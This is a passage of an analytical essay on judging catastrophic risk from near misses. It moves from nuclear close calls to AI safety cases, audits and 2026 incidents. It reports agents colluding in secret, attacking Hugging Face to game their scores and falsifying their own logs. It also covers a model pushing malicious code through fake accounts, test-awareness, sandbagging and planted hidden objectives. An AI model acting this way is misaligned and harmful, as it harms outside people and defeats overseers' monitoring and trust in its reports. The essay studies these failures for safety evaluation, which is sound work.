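The anthropic shadow may weaken this evidence further. If a nuclear war would certainly have killed everyone, Ćirković and colleagues' argument would remove even the 2 to 1, whereas Thomas would keep it. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a war, the shadow would be slight. With a 50% chance of war over the whole period, Ćirković and colleagues' formula implies that 47% of surviving worlds would have had one. In either case, the larger problem is that 77 years is a short time in which to measure a small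 annual risk. The risk has also changed with the number of weapons, the warning systems and the politics of the countries that have them.

### What the close calls add

Because people can learn so little from the quiet years, historians have looked for occasions when a nuclear war nearly began. War was avoided each time, but for different reasons.

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and its computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. This looks like a defence that worked, because the separate sensors would be available next time. But the warning system had also failed, and officers might have checked less calmly during a political crisis.

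Luck seems to have played a greater part on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, persuaded him not to use it. Arkhipov used good judgement, but the navy had not put him on that submarine to restrain the captain. Historians still disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

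Stanislav Petrov's case is harder to classify. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few. The system had registered reflected sunlight as missile launches. A different officer might have passed on the warning as genuine, but Soviet leaders would still have had to believe it and order an attack.

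Suppose historians agree on eight serious close calls over 77 years. An optimist had expected one close call per century, each with a 1% chance of leading to war, for an annual risk of 1 in 10,000. A pessimist had expected one per decade, each with a 10% chance, for an annual risk of 1 in 100. The number of close calls favours the pessimist by about 100,000 to 1, while the absence of war after all eight favours the optimist by only about 2 to 1.

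The optimist can admit that close calls are common and still reject the pessimist's annual risk. If the optimist lowers the assumed chance of war in each close call to 1 in 1,000, the annual estimate stays almost exactly at the original 1 in 10,000. The list therefore refutes the optimist's reason for the estimate but not the estimate itself, and the disagreement is now about how likely each close call was to become a war.

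Eight harmless outcomes show with 95% confidence only that the average chance of a close call becoming a catastrophe was below about 31%. Multiplying this by eight close calls in 77 years gives an upper limit of about 3.2% a year, only slightly below the 3.9% from counting the years without a catastrophe. A much lower limit requires evidence about the steps that would have turned a close call into a catastrophe but did not happen.

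Reactor analysts have measured failure rates for many of the steps that can lead to an accident, but nobody has a comparable rate for frightened leaders deciding whether to launch. Reactor precursors are also useful because they are reported, whereas governments keep many close calls between nuclear powers secret. Arkhipov's story became widely known only about forty years after the event. A longer list of close calls may therefore mean that the world has become more dangerous, or only that more archives have opened.

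## What stands in for the catastrophe in AI safety

No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind these safety claims are about, so developers and their critics argue from tests that a model fails, incidents that did limited damage, and faults that researchers have planted. Precursor events at nuclear reactors can stand in for a meltdown because they lie on the same causal path, analysts know which further steps would lead to a meltdown and roughly how likely each one is, and owners have to report them. The AI evidence meets some of those conditions and falls well short on others.

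### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

AI developers have begun to write safety cases like those for reactors and vehicles. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arguments for such a case. An *inability* argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. A *control* argument is that the model has the ability but safeguards would stop it from causing the harm. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the model has the ability but people can trust the model not to use it.

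Inability has a major advantage over the other two, because someone can refute it without a catastrophe. To test whether a model can break into a well-defended network, researchers can build a copy of one and let the model try. If it gets in, they have refuted the claim of inability without hurting anyone. No equally safe experiment would show what a model would do if it could really take over.

A model's failure in the copied network is weaker evidence, because the testers may have given it poor tools or an unusually hard task, or the model may have been holding back. Barrett and colleagues also note that criminals may improve the model after release with data the testers never had. In terms of the four conditions, the test is usually on the right causal path, since an attacker would need the ability being tested, but the testers may not have thought of every path.

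Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case for the claim that a model posed no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Being 95% confident that all seven held required about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, overall confidence would be 48%. If the harm were serious enough to call for 99.9% overall, each component would need about 99.986%, and a full safety case has many more components. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that there is no backup argument, so a better-designed case could require less confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method could reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

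To supply the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a small OpenAI model how likely each of eight doubts about the case was to be justified, showed them a summary of the group's answers, and asked again, for up to five rounds. The group's estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the doubts and 19% for the eighth, that models might scheme to get round the testers' efforts. When the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, the answers moved by only a few percentage points. That makes the method reproducible, but copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. The method did well when the researchers checked it against 100 forecasting questions whose answers had become known, but no such check exists for whether a model would scheme.

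People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side just as hard. Outsiders who reviewed a missile-defence system, for example, found that it could launch by accident. AI companies have started to allow outside review.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, regularly reports on the risk of catastrophe from its own systems. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered models up to 15 July and rated the risk from *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February.

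One step in the argument is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without anyone noticing. Anthropic supports this with four kinds of evidence, which are experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of how the company trained its current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. It says some of these make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Four that each favour safety by 3 to 1 would together favour it by 81 to 1. But if a model that hides its aims would have looked the same in all four, the total could be little better than 3 to 1. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness, listing among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

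METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

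The reviewers and the company therefore gave the same answer for different reasons, and the difference will matter more as models improve. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that a model is able to cause one, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that nobody would stop it. With invented figures of 1%, 10% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If the next model is 90% likely to be able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises ninetyfold to 4.5%, even if the model's aims and the safeguards stay the same. The safeguards would probably also work less well, since a more capable model should be harder to stop.

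An inability claim can also become harder to check as it becomes less likely to be true. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities a model would need to speed up AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. In February, Anthropic had argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR found, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company had not adequately supported this claim. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company sets such a threshold to have time to prepare before a model becomes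 dangerous, and it loses some of that time if nobody can tell until months later whether a model has crossed it.

Once a developer can no longer argue that its models are unable to cause a catastrophe, it has to argue that they would behave well or that its safeguards would hold. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provided some direct evidence about both.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

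OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these took part in the attack. Many had received exercises that an oversight had made impossible, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score. The investigators thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignments. Some risked their own scores to gather information for the group. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed.

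This outcome decisively disproved two ordinary safety claims, that these agents would stay isolated and that they would keep to their tasks. Joe Carlsmith had expected it to be difficult to stop AI systems much more intelligent than people from communicating privately, but it turned out to be difficult even with systems that were not much more intelligent than people.

The break-in is harder to use as evidence about a catastrophe. Many of the feared paths to catastrophe include unauthorised cooperation and attacks on outsiders, so the incident meets the first condition fairly well. But these agents were trying to get a passing score. To disempower anybody, they would have needed an aim that required it and the ability to continue after people noticed them. Nobody has drawn the event tree for the remaining steps or assigned probabilities to its branches. METR wants inquiries of this kind to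 establish whether agents would have gone further in different circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That is close to asking for the conditional accident probability.

The seven hundred attacking agents came from one company, had read the same messages and faced similar broken exercises. They are nothing like seven hundred independent trials, so their number helps less than it might seem to. Statistically, the incident is closer to one event, like the fire at Browns Ferry.

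It's also unclear how far a defence helped end the attack. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and the investigators did not know why so many had stopped together. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs. They had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it a major warning shot that might be the last in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It could be the last if later agents are better at hiding what they do. OpenAI seemed to treat the break-in as a warning, saying on 18 August that it would slow its development of models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

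### Mythos 5 and the replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident that month, while it was testing how well several models could hack. The models had internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but some of the activity had already been going on for a while.

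In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count for this model as 9 runs out of 43. If those are among the 122, the other models account for one run in 79. Nine out of 43 is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. This rate comes from one hacking exercise under permissive conditions, so it can't be applied to a model answering customers' questions.

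The institute then reran the AI model in a simulated copy of the original situation, changing one detail at a time. Because the model is a file, researchers can repeat this from the same starting point as often as they like, whereas nuclear engineers could not repeat the Browns Ferry fire with one valve changed. In principle, such replays can estimate how often one step towards disaster leads to the next, a number that reactor analysts have had to take from their own models.

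*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used replays to test whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the people it was attacking were simulated, as it had frequently reasoned. If it did, it might have behaved well towards people it knew to be real. The replays gave little support for this explanation. The model's reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid, and it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less marked results in other companies' models.

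They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model has written that it is in a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 was wrong about this, and its targets were real people. A model that readily concludes that its victims aren't real is a danger to real people, whether or not the belief is sincere.

Replays can measure how often Mythos 5 attacks a software project, but nobody has specified what would have to happen next for such an attack to become a catastrophe. A simulation also cannot include everything the real world would, and the model may detect what is missing.

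### When newer models behave better and recognise the test

In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and wrote more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the institute disagree about how to interpret this. Better training could explain the drop in attacks, but so could the models' greater awareness of being tested.

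Awareness alone could produce the whole improvement, as an invented example shows. An old model never recognises a replay and attacks in 20% of them. A new model recognises 90% of replays and attacks in 2% of those, but it still attacks in 20% of the rest, so its overall rate is 3.8%. The new model is as dangerous as the old one in situations it takes to be real, but anyone comparing the two overall rates would conclude that the developer had removed four-fifths of the problem.

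Comparing attack rates in recognised and unrecognised replays would help only if a model that recognises a test always writes that it has. More frequent remarks about testing might mean that newer models state a suspicion that older ones had but did not write down. The replays that a model fails to recognise may also differ from the others in some way that affects its behaviour. A cleaner experiment would change only the model's belief about whether it is being tested, for instance by making the same scenario more or less realistic in ways unrelated to the temptation.

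When a model recognises a test, its bad behaviour is stronger evidence of danger than its good behaviour is of safety. Suppose a dangerous model attacks in 10% of the replays that it recognises, and a safe one in 0.1%. An attack is then 100 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, while a replay without an attack is only about 1.1 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. The institute is therefore right to advise taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model suspects a test, but this advice does not justify taking good behaviour equally seriously.

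### Planting a fault and looking for it

Researchers need to know whether their methods would find a hidden fault in a model. They can't learn this from ordinary models, because when a search finds nothing, they don't know whether there was anything to find. So some of them build a model with a hidden fault and ask colleagues to look for it.

Software engineers had the same idea in the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM suggested planting known bugs in a program before testing it. If testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 natural ones, they have presumably found about 80% of the natural ones too. That makes about 50 natural bugs, with 10 still to find. The most important assumption, which the method doesn't test, is that natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are only half as easy to find, the program began with 100 natural bugs, and 60 are left.

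The best-known study of this kind with a language model is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), whose first author is Sam Marks, Yudkowsky's critic in the dispute over the one-try argument. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated systems that score models during training, including by exploiting those systems' supposed flaws. They invented 52 such flaws and described them in documents used to train the model. One supposed flaw was that the systems gave higher ratings to recipes containing chocolate, and the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. The model also exploited flaws that the documents described but that it had never been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. The model did not disclose this aim when asked about it.

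Four teams then examined the model without knowing what its hidden aim was. Three found it by searching the training data, questioning the model in unusual ways, and using tools that pick out concepts in its internal workings. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but with so small a sample their true success rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 99%. The exercise also tested only one model, which had a hidden aim, so it cannot show how often auditors would report a hidden aim in a model that had none. If auditors never raise false alarms and find 75% of hidden aims, a clean audit is 4 times as likely for a model without a hidden aim as for a model with one. If they would find only 20% of hidden aims that arise naturally, it is 1.25 times as likely.

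The main issue is therefore how closely the planted fault resembles a natural one, which could be harder or easier to find. Marks and colleagues planted the aim using thousands of documents that discussed it openly, so searching the training data was bound to be productive. A natural fault might emerge gradually from training for something else and leave no such trail. It might also be one that nobody had thought of, whereas researchers can only plant faults they can imagine. On the other hand, the researchers had trained this model to conceal its aim, and many natural faults would not come with such training. The model was also much weaker than today's. Searchers did less well in later work at the UK institute, where one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and another could not reliably tell them from ordinary ones.

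A planted fault stands in for the catastrophe only indirectly. It tests the people who would have to give the warning against a known answer, which most of the evidence in this field cannot do. Anthropic's risk report draws on related experiments with deliberately bad training and concludes from them only that severe hidden misalignment is somewhat unlikely. Incidents could supply the missing comparison with natural faults. Mythos 5 had a natural fault that is now public. Researchers could give the model to auditors who had never heard of the July incident and see whether their methods would have predicted it.

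### What has to be reported

American reactor owners must report failures that harmed nobody, and without that rule there would be no precursor programme. Laws on AI mostly begin with the harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main ones:

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
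| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; or a model's deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

New York has adopted California's definition, in which only the last category can apply before anyone is hurt. The EU's definition covers harm that has happened and leaves out near misses.

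Even that category is narrow. Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a software project, rather than its own developer, during a test run by a government body. The OpenAI agents did try to falsify records that their developer might use to check on them, but lawyers could argue either way about whether this materially raised catastrophic risk. The details of both incidents are known because the organisations involved chose to publish them and, in OpenAI's case, to let investigators in. If the NRC had collected only events that caused serious harm, its list for the ten years to 2024 would have omitted most or all of its 74 precursors.

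Few governments have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in an assessment led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*) had them, based on public information up to the end of August. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting near misses with AI. In 2025 an expert group convened by California's governor recommended a system for reporting harm from AI in use. The group also urged lawmakers to use evidence from modelling and adversarial tests rather than wait for observed harm (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

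A legal duty to report covers only what a company has noticed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models might have reached the internet by mistake, and in July disclosed three incidents in which the models got into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

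The wider search is reassuring because it found all four known cases again. Those cases work a little like Mills's planted bugs. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner and involved the same mistake, so finding them is only weak evidence that the search would find something different. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, and a model that tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour when it acts may also overlook it when it reviews. People still catch a good deal that machines miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which 38.3% of incidents were detected through human reports rather than automated monitors.

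Some failures might never look like incidents. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most consequential ones are often plausible, spread across several systems, and soon accepted as normal. People who use an AI system every day without trouble come to rely on it more than its record justifies, and serious failures are too rare to correct them. Something similar happened with the shuttle's foam. The essay does not estimate how common such failures are, and an estimate would be hard to get if people stop noticing them.

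This is the weakest point for the four conditions. Analysts can estimate roughly what share of reactor accident precursors is reported to them, but they can't do the same for AI incidents. A rise in reported AI incidents could therefore mean that models are getting worse, that there are more models, or that companies have started looking for incidents.

### Could preventing small failures make things worse?

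Everything so far assumes that people should prevent failures where they can and learn from the ones that get through. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present an argument that prevention itself may be harmful. They ask the reader to picture a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not save her, but it will help her to climb higher before she falls, so a kind bystander should refuse. Their version for AI has four premises:

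1. A safety failure is certain to occur.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

They conclude that people should not provide safety measures. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so neither incident of July 2026 would count. They don't intend the argument to apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels do not grow more dangerous over time. They present the argument as a puzzle, in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion hardly anybody can accept, and invite readers to say which premise is wrong.

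An optimist would reject premise 1 and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people, and that precision is harder than destruction, as hitting a bullseye is harder than hitting a wall. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance between the two would fluctuate, and one bad moment might be enough for a catastrophe.

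Others would accept that failure is coming and try to soften it, as a net does for a climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that nets can keep protecting her as she climbs higher. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock might be worth having, even though they help her climb higher, because they also give her something to grab as she falls. Some AI safety measures, such as monitoring that can also shut a system down, look more like handles than like chalk, which only improves her grip.

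The reply to Cappelen and colleagues that bears most on stand-in outcomes is that later failures count as well as the first. They give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but it also saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the case is less simple if losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. That is a fair point, but it makes their argument depend on people learning from early disasters, and elsewhere they doubt that people could learn fast enough to keep up with AI.

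A rough calculation shows how much depends on this and on the certainty in premise 1. Without safety measures, suppose there will be an early failure that kills 10,000 people. With probability *r* it shocks everyone into changes that prevent a later one, which would otherwise kill a million. Safety measures prevent the early failure but leave a probability *f* of the later one. They are the better choice if

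*f* × 1,000,000 < 10,000 + (1 − *r*) × 1,000,000

or *r* < 1.01 − *f*. If the later failure is certain in spite of the measures (*f* = 1), they do more harm than good as soon as the early disaster has more than a 1% chance of bringing people to their senses. If the measures cut its probability to one half, the early disaster would need a better than 51% chance. So the argument is strong against measures that only postpone failure, and much weaker against any that make it substantially less likely.

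Near misses weaken the argument further. An early failure is useful for what people learn from it, but the break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to promise a slowdown without anyone dying. If people can learn from events that their defences stopped, they don't have to choose between preventing harm and finding out what was about to go wrong. The argument still applies to safety work that suppresses every visible sign of a fault but leaves the fault in place, which can lead to a worse failure later.

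### Whether these events are outcomes at all

Many alignment researchers regard incidents, replays and audits as real outcomes rather than stand-ins for a catastrophe. They try to develop methods that make models do what people intend. Anthropic had applied such methods to Mythos 5, and the model still attacked a stranger's software project. On this view, the attack was a real failure of those methods. Researchers can change the training, replay the incident and see within weeks whether the new model does better. Most fields of engineering have advanced this way, and researchers who dismissed their only failures as irrelevant would have no evidence with which to correct their methods.

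Sceptics reply that the outcomes are evidence for a different claim. The claim at issue is about what a model would do if it could win, but every model so far has been in a position where it could not, and a lower rate of attack only describes behaviour in that position. Repeated correction may also make the evidence worse. Developers fix the misbehaviour they catch, so after enough rounds the remaining misbehaviour will be the kind they don't catch. A year without incidents could then mean either that the models are good or that the monitors are no longer good enough.

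In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

The two camps are partly talking about different safety claims. One is "This agent will keep to its assigned task." Its decisive outcomes occur often enough to count, so research can make steady progress on it. The other is "This agent would not seize power if it could," and nobody would want to observe the outcomes that would decide it. People who expect progress on the first claim to help with the second assume that the same underlying trait governs both. Developers can partly test that assumption by training a model not to attack software projects, then checking whether it also becomes more honest and more willing to accept correction in situations the training didn't cover. If it does, they have probably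 changed something general. If nothing else improves, they have fixed only that one behavior.
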